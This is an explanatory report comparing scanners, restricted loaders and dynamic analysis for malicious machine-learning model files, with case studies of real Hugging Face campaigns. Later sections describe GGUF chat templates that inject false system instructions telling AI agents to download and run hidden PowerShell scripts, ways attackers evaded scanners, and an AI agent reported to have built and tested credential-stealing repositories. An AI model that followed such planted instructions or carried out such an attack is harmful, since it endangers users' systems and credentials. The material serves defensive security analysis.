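Over three runs with the default settings, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In seven, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the trace lacked the information needed to show that the file was harmless. A person can often resolve such cases because DITTO supplies the relevant steps along with the verdict. PickleScan and ModelScan give only the name of the suspicious function.

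Nobody outside the project has yet published a comparable test of DITTO. It missed none of the 92 files, but its true false-negative rate could still be about 3%, even for attacks like those in the benchmark. New attacks could be harder to detect, particularly if they include text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO detected the one such file that Qin and colleagues tried, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed. Using an online language model also means sending part of the file's trace to another company, which may be unacceptable if the model being inspected is confidential.

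### How SafePickle's classifiers performed

Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. They labeled the files by translating the pickle programs into Python and inspecting the code. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files held back for testing and flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones.

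These percentages fit a test on only 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with two misses and four false alarms. The reported F1 score is 0.900, but the usual formula gives 0.824 for those counts. The higher figure matches the average of the F1 scores for detecting malicious files and for recognising harmless ones. The paper compares this figure with ordinary F1 scores for scanners such as PickleScan, which overstates the classifier's advantage.

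The classifier did worse on files from another source, the PickleBall collection, where it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files and flagged only 7% of the harmless ones. The classifier seems to have learned some features that are specific to its training collection. However, it detected all nine malicious files that the researchers had packaged in ways other scanners could not read, and it took less than a millisecond per file.

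General antivirus tools missed most of the malicious files. ClamAV caught 3.8% of those in SafePickle's own collection and 26.8% of those in PickleBall's, which suggests that the support for model files that Cisco advertises is far from complete. VirusTotal caught 7.7% in both collections, but Ohayon and colleagues only looked up each file's fingerprint, so VirusTotal could recognise a file only if someone had submitted an identical copy before.

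### Why the results for Fickling conflict

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in its test and correctly classified 99% of the safe ones. Lan et al. and Qin et al. found that it flagged nearly every safe file, while Ohayon et al. found that it flagged a share between these two results.

| Test | Version and mode | Harmless test files | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
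| Trail of Bits | Machine-learning allowlist | Public Hugging Face files | 1% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | A development version, rule-based warnings | Their own Hugging Face collection | 14% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | The same version and mode | PickleBall's collection | 43% |
| Qin and colleagues | Latest version at the time, default allowlist | Mostly real models | 99.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | 0.1.12, mode not named | 50 constructed families | 100% |

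Most of the conflict probably comes from testing two different features. Fickling's documentation describes a general safety check for any pickle file and a separate protection for machine-learning programs. The general check is older, and Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) already shows how to run it from the command line. The machine-learning protection has a longer allowlist, which includes imports from popular machine-learning libraries. It stops a program from loading a model if the file imports anything not on the list.

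Trail of Bits measured its 99% with the machine-learning allowlist. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist of only a few built-in Python types, such as `set` and `bool`, which matches the general check. PyTorch models must import PyTorch functions to rebuild their tensors, so a check with such a short allowlist will flag almost any real model. Lan and colleagues probably used the general check too, since they scanned files without loading them.

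The test files explain another part of the difference. Trail of Bits built its allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories and tested it on files from public Hugging Face repositories, so the test files were likely to use the same imports as the files behind the list. Less popular models will probably cause more false alarms. Lan and colleagues instead built harmless files with custom objects, which even the longer allowlist might reject.

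The definitions also differ. Trail of Bits considers a file safe if all its imports are safe, while Lan and colleagues consider a file harmless if it does no harm, even when it uses an import that could. If a scanner flags a harmless file with a risky import, Trail of Bits would therefore count a correct detection, and Lan and colleagues would count a false positive.

Trail of Bits created its malicious test files by inserting payloads into clean ones. An allowlist catches any payload that needs an import outside the list, so the perfect detection rate is mainly evidence that the list contains none of the functions those payloads used. An attacker would instead look for a dangerous function that the list permits by mistake.

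Ohayon and colleagues' intermediate results are harder to explain. In their own collection, Fickling also caught only 57% of the malicious files, far fewer than in the other tests. Fickling grades its findings by severity, so a test that counted only the more serious ones would produce fewer false alarms but miss more malicious files.

Fickling's false-positive rate depends on which check is used and which models are scanned, so neither 1% nor 99.5% applies in general. Teams can expect few false alarms from the machine-learning allowlist on popular models, though perhaps more than 1%. When the general check is used on PyTorch models, an alarm provides almost no information.

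Results for the other scanners also vary. PickleScan flagged 7% of the harmless files in PickleBall's collection, 28.7% in PickleBench and all of them in SafePickle's own collection. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, but Kellas and colleagues, who assembled that collection, found that model scanners including ModelScan raised few false alarms. Both groups used the same files, so the difference probably comes from the version of ModelScan or from how the researchers ran it and read its output.

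### Files labelled "Safe" that no scanner could read

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face by uploading, with the company's permission, files that demonstrated six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. Each malicious file opened a command shell. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, a harmless one, or none. The test did not include VirusTotal.

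| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function disguised as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode turned off from within | Suspicious | No result | None |
| Older HDF5 format, malicious Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Current Keras format, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, two files with misleading names | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
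| Malicious pickle for the Skops documentation flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, in both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, in both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue for any file. PickleScan classified every file, including the malicious pickle, as "not a pickle" because it relied on file extensions.

Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict from any scanner, which helped when only one scanner recognised an attack, as with the function disguised as a layer. Protect AI had added a definition for that kind of threat after the flaw the researchers found became public. The result therefore shows that scanners can catch up with a published attack, but it provides little evidence about whether they can catch a new one.

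The same rule also causes false alarms. JFrog's scanner, which is meant to reduce such errors, labeled harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" and described them as containing malicious code. A Lambda layer that did nothing therefore got the same label as one that opened a command shell.

The two Skops files are the most worrying case because none of the scanners supported the format, yet the hub combined "No issue", "not a model" and "not a pickle" into "Safe". More accurate detection would not fix this, because no scanner had analysed the files. Hugging Face could fix it by showing "not checked" when no scanner supports a format. Until it does, users can check whether any of the scanners supports a file's format before loading it.

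### When malicious files are rare

In PickleBench, about one file in 11 is malicious. On a model hub, the share is probably much lower, so, as with backdoor detectors, more of the alarms would be false. If π is the share of files that are malicious, the number of false alarms for each malicious file caught is

(1 − π) × false-positive rate ÷ (π × (1 − false-negative rate))

If one file in 10,000 were malicious and DITTO performed as well as it did in the test, it would catch all 100 malicious files in a million but also flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 93% in PickleBench, and its F1 score would fall from 0.966 to about 0.03.

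The table applies the PickleBench error rates to the same million files. It assumes that every scanner reaches a verdict on every file, which makes ModelScan in particular look better than it is.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per malicious file caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100 | 7,000 | 70 |
| ModelScan | 92 | 49,000 | 535 |
| PickleScan | 100 | 287,000 | 2,870 |
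| Fickling, default allowlist | 99 | 995,000 | 10,070 |

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing DITTO's false alarms would take nearly 1,200 hours, and reviewing PickleScan's would take almost 48,000. A hub could reduce this work by handling similar cases together. Many YOLO models, for example, use `getattr` in the same harmless way, so a reviewer could approve that pattern once.

False alarms are much easier for a small team to handle. One that downloads 200 pickle files a year can expect one or two false alarms from DITTO and about 57 from PickleScan. It could investigate DITTO's individually and often avoid PickleScan's by choosing a Safetensors version of the same model.

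If one in 10,000 files is malicious, a clean verdict from ModelScan would reduce the chance that a given file is malicious to about one in 113,000, based on the scanner's PickleBench error rates. This calculation assumes that attackers' files resemble those in the benchmark. But ModelScan is free, so an attacker can run it on a malicious file before publishing and keep changing the file until it passes. Against that attacker, the measured false-negative rate does not apply, and a clean verdict may provide almost no protection.

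## Tests of restricted loaders and of observing a file as it runs

Restricted loaders and dynamic analysis rely less than static scanners do on recognising an attack before the file runs. A restricted loader refuses any operation outside a permitted set, whether or not anyone has seen it used in an attack. Dynamic analysis runs the file in isolation and records what it does to the computer.

### PyTorch's weights_only loader

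PyTorch, the main library for building models, includes a restricted loader for its pickle-based files. The setting `weights_only=True` turns it on and has been the default since version 2.6.

The loader suits files that contain a state dict, a table that maps each parameter's name to its tensor. Rebuilding this table takes very few functions. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the loader permits only these functions and some basic types, and cannot import anything else while it reads a file. The letter-counting program shown earlier would fail at its second step because `len`, though harmless, is not permitted.

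Users can add functions and classes to the allowed set. PyTorch can list the ones a file needs without loading it, and the user must then decide which of them to trust. The list omits types that the file builds during loading. The error message also mentions the easier option of turning the restriction off and accepting that the file may run any code.

PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off for old files that store a whole model object. mikaylagawarecki gave the same advice in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers about the new default. This is reasonable for a file the user saved, but dangerous for one downloaded from a stranger.

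Kellas and colleagues measured how often the loader would reject popular models, using the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories in their survey that offered only pickle models. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) held at least one file that the default settings would reject. All the rejections were due to 36 functions and classes, many from NumPy and Transformers. Reviewing these would take little work, although some may be too powerful to permit.

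Some libraries avoid these failures by turning the restriction off for their users. An administrator can override this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. Models that need functions the restriction blocks will then fail to load instead of silently loading in the unsafe mode.

### Flaws in the restriction

The loader has had two serious flaws, both reported by the researcher Ji'Zhou. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) describes the first, CVE-2025-32434, which let a file run commands even with `weights_only=True`, a setting that PyTorch's security page had described as safe. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and also made the loader the default, so the people exposed were those who had deliberately chosen the safer setting in an older version.

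The flaw that followed in January 2026, CVE-2026-24747, did not require a forbidden function. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader failed to check some instructions and the declared sizes of tensors, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency found no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total (GCVE, 2026).

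An allowlist of functions cannot prevent errors in the loader's own code. PyTorch's documentation says that memory corruption may still be possible and that the loader does not stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources. Updates also reach users unevenly. *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the Debian Linux security tracker, lists Debian's packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

*ShadowPickle* reports bypassing the loader in PyTorch 2.9.1 when the victim had already installed a malicious Python package. An attacker who can get such a package installed hardly needs the model file, because the package can run code by itself. The paper says the researchers would inform PyTorch but records no response.

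### How PickleBall derives a permitted set

PickleBall, the restricted loader by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single permitted set with one for each class of model. A model's library defines the objects that the model contains, so its source code shows which functions a harmless file should need. PickleBall works in four steps:

1. Someone gives it the library's source code and the name of the model's class.
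2. It examines that class. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the function that the method returns goes on two lists: functions a file may import and functions it may call. Otherwise, the class goes only on the import list.
3. It repeats step 2 for the types of data that the class uses and, where there is no `__reduce__` method, for its subclasses. It stops when it finds no new classes.
4. When a user loads a model, a modified pickle machine checks the file's imports and calls against the two lists.

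Suppose a library has a class `Model` that holds a tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk. PickleBall puts `Model` on the import list and the weight-reading function on both lists. If a file also tries to call a function that runs operating-system commands, PickleBall blocks the call because nothing in the library's definition of `Model` requires that function.

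The analysis can miss some of what a model file imports, because Python programs can attach new data to an object after creating it. Some libraries, for example, add a record of the training run to the finished model. When a file imports an unlisted function, PickleBall therefore substitutes a placeholder that does nothing, and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Twelve models from Flair, a library for processing text, loaded this way because they never used the placeholders.

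### What PickleBall's test found

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and gave the same output as under ordinary loading.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models under every library's policy and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%).

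| Library that made the models | Harmless models | Loaded with weights_only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always rejected. Even in those libraries, PickleBall loaded fewer than half the models. Of its 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models whose files refer to some components by shortened names that did not match the policy. Handling those names better might prevent most of the failures.

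The perfect result on malicious files is less informative, because those files called functions that no ordinary model needs. An attacker who knew the policy would try to do harm using only permitted functions, and the policies leave some room for that. Models from the sentence_transformers library, for example, called two functions, but their policy permitted 61. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack built only from permitted functions, but they do not rule one out.

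PickleBall increased the time taken to unpickle a model by an average of 2.6%. The comparison used a slower pickle machine written in Python, so the slowdown relative to Python's usual optimised version is probably larger. The median delay was 0.42 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

### Who maintains the policies

PyTorch's developers maintain the default set for `weights_only`, and users are responsible for anything they add. Kellas and colleagues want library maintainers to generate and distribute a PickleBall policy with each library release. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds.

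Preparing the source code took longer. The researchers had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis software could not read some newer Python features or the type descriptions in comments. They changed roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, and copied in code from other libraries when the analysis needed it. A library's maintainers could reasonably do this work, but someone who only wants to try a downloaded model probably would not.

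A policy may also need to match the library's version. One PyAnnote model failed because it used a function that the current library keeps only for compatibility with older files. In the only update the researchers examined, however, the old and new policies were 90% alike and loaded the same models.

PickleBall also assumes the library is trustworthy. If an attacker supplies both the model and the library, the policy will permit whatever functions the attacker wrote into the model's class.

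### How MOAT observes a model

Restricted loaders control what happens during loading, but some attacks run only when the model processes an input. MOAT, designed by Digregorio and colleagues, can observe both phases by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program.

Observing system calls does not help much without a good rule for judging them. The earlier tool ModelTracer looked mainly for a few suspicious calls, such as those that start a program or open a network connection. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in PickleBall's test, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

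MOAT instead uses an allowlist of expected actions for each combination of framework and phase. Such lists are easier to write for models than for software in general. A text editor and a web browser do very different things, but two PyTorch models make similar requests while loading, even if their outputs differ greatly, because the same framework handles most of the loading. The lists also distinguish between files, so they allow reading the model but not the system's password file.

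To build the lists, the researchers generated 600 harmless models and collected about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. They ran these models, recorded their actions and checked each proposed entry by hand to confirm that an attacker could not abuse it. Each final list has 4 to 21 entries. An experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add another framework.

An inspection begins by starting the framework and the libraries it needs, so that their normal start-up activity isn't mistaken for the model's. MOAT then marks the start of loading or inference, compares each system call with the list, and marks the end. The working version, RE-MOAT, runs on Linux. It covers loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras but only inference in TensorFlow, and it does not cover training. It logs unexpected actions without stopping them, so inspections need to run on an isolated computer.

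### How much the absence of errors proves

Digregorio and colleagues report no errors in three tests, which provide different kinds of evidence.

The first test used 31 proofs of concept, files built to demonstrate an attack. Four used the TensorFlow technique described earlier, 23 used eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, and four used a Keras flaw that was not yet public. MOAT flagged all 31. The researchers had set the lists of expected actions beforehand and wrote no rules for particular flaws, so this is good evidence that MOAT can catch a new attack if its effects are of a known kind. They had found the unpublished flaw while studying harmless Keras models, when they saw in MOAT's records that one type of layer loaded a second model from outside the file.

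#### Real models

In the largest test, MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Because MOAT raised no false alarms, its false-positive rate on similar files is probably below one in 26,000. At that rate, a million files would produce fewer than 40 false alarms, compared with about 7,000 at DITTO's measured rate.

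The test does not show how many malicious files MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the 23 flagged files and not the remaining 77,951. They also observed these models only during loading, so malicious code that ran during inference would have gone undetected.

Another 10,815 files, 12% of those collected, were left out because they needed libraries that the researchers had not installed. These files may behave less predictably than the rest, so they could cause more false alarms.

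#### Models with known labels

The third test used 334 models from PickleBall's collection, and its result depended on the definition of "malicious". Under the original labels, MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files. The researchers relabelled all 21 as harmless because the files did not harm the computer. Eighteen did little more than print a message, and the other three failed before running their payload, prepared code without running it, or relied on a missing script.

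| Tool | Original labels: harmless flagged or blocked (of 254) | Original labels: malicious missed (of 80) | New labels: harmless flagged or blocked (of 275) | New labels: malicious missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights_only | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The new labels make sense for a tool that detects harmful effects, but a team would still have good reason to reject these files, as both restricted loaders did. Even under the new labels, 59 malicious files are too few to rule out a false-negative rate of about 5%.

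#### Payloads that do nothing during the test

Dynamic analysis can record only what happens while it is running. Three more malicious files had payloads that used a part of Python that exists only on Windows. The researchers had to leave them out because the files could not have shown their dangerous behaviour on the test computers, which ran Linux.

An attacker could create the same problem deliberately with a payload that waits for a certain date or input, or checks whether someone is observing it. Digregorio and colleagues built no defence against such payloads. They knew of no malicious model that used this evasion, but a payload that stays inactive during tests would be hard to discover. A restricted loader has an advantage here because it refuses a forbidden function regardless of when the payload would have acted.

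Monitoring a model for as long as it is in use would catch a delayed payload when it acted. RE-MOAT is too slow for this, and the researchers suggest speeding it up by recording system calls inside the operating system's kernel. The monitor would also have to block the action, since a password may already have been stolen by the time a warning appears.

#### Changes that cause no unusual system calls

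MOAT does not cover inserted instructions or altered weights. A chat template that adds a sentence to the prompt only changes text in memory. Altered weights change the results of multiplications, and the calculations themselves make no system calls. In both cases, the program can make the same system calls as it would with an untampered model, even though the answers are wrong.

Restricted loaders do not stop backdoors in the weights either. A state dict with a backdoor contains the same types of object as a clean one, so `weights_only` loads it normally. PickleBall's threat model excludes changes to the weights.

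### Isolation

Running a model in isolation limits the damage if every check fails. PyTorch's security policy, which Debian's *SECURITY.md* reproduces, recommends running untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. A container separates a program from the rest of the system but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is usually harder for malicious code to escape because it has its own kernel.

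An isolated environment's access to data and networks matters as much as its type. A container that includes the user's home folder and cloud passwords exposes much of what a payload would look for on the user's own computer. A safer procedure is to download the files first, disconnect the network, and load the model in an environment without credentials or private data. The inspector can then delete the environment, along with any changes the payload made in it.

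Isolation works well with observation. MOAT checks each system call as the program makes it, so it can record an attempted connection even if the network is off. But with no network, a payload that needs to download more code will show only its first step.

Isolation does not show whether a file is safe, so a team that tests a model in a sealed container and then moves the same file to a server with customer data has only postponed the risk.

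### Converting a file to Safetensors

Converting a pickle-based model to Safetensors gives later users a file that contains no program. The conversion still has to read the original file, and if it uses an ordinary pickle loader, any payload runs on the computer doing the conversion.

Hugging Face's own conversion service, which was intended to make models safer, had this weakness. In 2024, The Hacker News reported research by the security company HiddenLayer showing that an attacker could hijack the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. The attacker could then tamper with other models submitted to the service, or propose changes to any repository on the site under the name of the official conversion bot.

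Converting a file to Safetensors is safer with an up-to-date PyTorch and `weights_only=True`, inside an isolated environment. If the loader rejects the file, the inspector can review the functions it does not allow or look for another copy of the model. Even in isolation, loading the file without restrictions could let a payload alter the weights before the converter saves them, producing a valid Safetensors file that contains the wrong model.

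The inspector can check for this without loading the original again. According to PyTorch, its current format is normally a ZIP archive that stores the tensors' numbers in separate files from the pickle program. A tool can extract those numbers and compare them with those in the Safetensors file, provided the conversion did not change their precision or layout. The comparison should run on a different computer from the conversion.

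The Safetensors format has needed corrections too. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library did not check the header strictly enough against the size of the data. An attacker could add bytes to make the file valid in another format as well, so two programs might read the same file as different models. The rule that tensors must account for every byte after the header prevents this if the loader enforces it.

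Conversion leaves behind anything that isn't a tensor, but a backdoor in the weights survives because the converter copies the numbers faithfully.

The original pickle file often remains in the repository after conversion, where a program may still load it. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Users who want only the converted weights can avoid these pickle files by downloading just the weights file by name.

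## What has been found on public model repositories

The share of public models that can run code when loaded depends on which models researchers count. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files, which can do this, in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most pickle files are harmless. Researchers have scanned the whole hub and investigated individual uploads for malicious ones, and have found several attacks aimed at real users.

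### Two measurements of pickle use

The two samples are too different to show a trend, although the figures look like a steep fall in little more than a year. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, so their 16,661 could contain models published before Safetensors existed, while Qin and colleagues included only repositories created within one twelve-month period. The two figures could both be true in the same month. For example, if a fifth of popular repositories are new, and pickle files appear in 9.3% of those and 54% of the older ones, the overall share is 45%.

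The teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues started from 13 extensions, then checked the files against results from Hugging Face's pickle scanner or, where there were none, ran their own checks, such as loading a file in an isolated container. Their checks ruled out 580 of 10,125 suspected files, or about 6%. A correction of that size would not bring 44.9% close to 9.3%, so the age of the repositories probably explains much more of the gap.

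To measure a trend, researchers would have to apply one method to repositories of similar age at several dates. Kellas and colleagues took measurements at ten dates over about two years, but included repositories of all ages. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising and exceeded 2.1 billion by March 2025. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, and a download count does not show which format people loaded. However, 21% of the models were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

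Qin and colleagues' lower figure suggests that most publishers of popular models now choose a format other than pickle. But some pickle-based models still reach many users. The most popular one in the newer sample, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Files that can run code, flagged files and malicious files

Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 files in the pickle format, which can run code. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of them and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning. The researchers classified all 21 files with the most serious label, "unsafe", as harmless, but this does not prove that the files with milder labels were clean.

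An early search by JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when a user loaded them, according to an Ars Technica article republished by HITB (2024). Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog described ten as "truly malicious".

*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's computer. A reverse shell does not show who made a file or why. One such model, since deleted, apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have built it, but it would still have put anyone who loaded it at risk.

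JFrog says its current scanner on Hugging Face eliminates 96% of the false positives from the hub's other scanners. This is the company's own claim about its product, and readers cannot tell from it what share of the remaining alarms are correct.

### What the hub-wide scans examined

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic search for malicious code on a model hub. It describes MalHug, a system that turns serialised models into readable code, searches the code for dangerous functions, traces how data moves through it, and compares the result with known attack patterns. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months on its internal copy of Hugging Face.

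MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. It also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets, at a time when loading a dataset ran its script by default. The payloads included reverse shells, code to steal passwords stored in browsers, and commands to gather information about the computer.

MalHug examined only dataset scripts, pickle and related formats, and Keras files in the HDF5 format. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure because they knew of no way for a GGUF file to inject code. They were considering attacks that run code directly. Two years later, attackers instead used GGUF templates to give instructions to users and AI agents.

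Those attacks came to light through a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which the security researcher Düzgün ran on 26 November 2026 for a project called Malspark. The scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün also analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

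Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The five repositories make up about one in 650,000 of all repositories on Hugging Face, or one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. These rates are far below MalHug's, but the two scans looked for different things, so the difference does not show that Hugging Face has become safer.

The count of five is also a lower bound. Düzgün's scan could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, and it did not cover other sites. It searched for suspicious templates and surplus bytes, so it could not detect a backdoor in the weights and could miss a template whose purpose was disguised. One attacker switched on the malicious templates in two of the five models on the day of the scan. Both models would have passed a templates-only scan a day earlier.

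### Pickle models that ran a payload and then broke

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face repositories whose PyTorch models contained a malicious pickle program. The program opened a reverse shell to a hard-coded IP address, then failed before rebuilding the model. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged either model as unsafe.

PickleScan first checked whether the whole program was valid, but the pickle machine runs instructions as it reads them. ReversingLabs tested this difference with a harmless program that wrote a short text file. PickleScan flagged the intact version. When the researchers damaged the program near its end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the damaged version still wrote the text file before failing.

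The two malicious models also used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why PickleScan missed them. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them either. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than a finished attack, which is plausible because loading them the usual way would not have triggered the payload.

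A benchmark evaluation would have ended in an error, with no score. PyTorch's standard loading function would have failed before reaching the pickle program, but a program that unpacked the file differently could have opened the reverse shell before reporting the error. The evaluator might then easily have taken the file for a damaged download and deleted it, without realising that someone else now had access to the computer.

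ReversingLabs' commercial scanner caught the models because its rules flag serialised data that can run code, start processes or open network connections. The company reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in under 24 hours. ReversingLabs gives no upload date, so it is unknown how long the models were online. Hugging Face then changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickle files.

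### A trojan that waited for a new template

Düzgün found two GGUF campaigns. The larger came from an account called Mir2k, which published two models with a Windows trojan after the last tensor. A second account, timdedid, published three models whose templates targeted AI agents.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, leaving 12 empty but giving them the names of models that people expected developers to release |
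| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with the trojan and a clean chat template |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, then replaces them again about nine hours later. Düzgün's scan finds all five models |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with the download count at 2,428 |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, with the count at 2,807 |
| 29 | A copy of one timdedid model is still available from Ollama, another source of models for local use |

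Mir2k's models were therefore online for at most six days, and their malicious templates for about two. The timdedid models were available for up to a week.

In the new template, Mir2k instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line program. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, spy through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template that the attacker switched on days later.

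#### What a benchmark would have shown for Mir2k

Before 26 November, a benchmark would have shown nothing unusual, because the template was clean and the software ignored the trojan. After the change, an evaluation that used the file's own template and generated full replies should have produced many that began with the strange command. Someone who read a few of them would have noticed it at once. The score might also have fallen, but a scoring program that extracted only the final answer could have hidden the problem. An evaluation with the template option off would not have revealed the problem.

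A score from 24 November also could not have reflected the template added two days later. A team that pinned the earlier version would have kept the clean template but still had the trojan in its file. Checking the file's length would have exposed the problem from the first day.

#### A trigger common enough to appear in a benchmark

The timdedid templates checked the user's latest message for a short phrase that begins many ordinary English questions. When the phrase appeared, they inserted a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Whether this worked depended on whether the model followed the instruction and what the agent had permission to do. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

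Laboratory studies of altered templates usually assume a trigger that a benchmark would miss, but this phrase was far more common. If each question had a 1% chance of containing it, a 500-question test would have a more than 99% chance of including it at least once. An evaluation that used the template would probably have triggered the attack many times. The model might then have answered some questions with attempts to call a tool, or partly followed the false instruction and given worse answers. But an evaluator who saw only a low score would more likely have blamed the model's small size and heavy modification than suspected an attack.

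#### Why the hub's scanners were silent

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. In the first Mir2k model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, compression had removed the recognisable marks of a Windows program. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the site's documentation, and that a 9-billion-parameter model like the one in Mir2k's most popular repository usually exceeds that even after quantisation.

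Düzgün's evidence for the campaigns is strong, although only one researcher did the scan. Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and KIberblick confirmed that the file on Ollama had the same cryptographic hash as one of the malicious files. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads, which the Hugging Face total does not include.

All five repositories advertised "uncensored" models, in which someone has removed the original model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Users usually have to get these versions from someone other than the original developer, so an unfamiliar publisher would not have looked odd.

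### Repositories built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described another campaign in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarises in detail. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested malicious repositories on Hugging Face. The person directing the agent is unknown.

The first repository claimed to hold a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model but contained code for stealing credentials. The agent had included three ways to run that code:

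- Python files that ran if the user allowed remote code.
- Two malicious pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default.
- A chat template that tried to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. Some other inference servers lack this protection.

The code collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings, then uploaded them to another Hugging Face repository controlled by the attacker. Because the data went to a site that model servers normally contact, a monitor that looked only for connections to unfamiliar addresses could have missed the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

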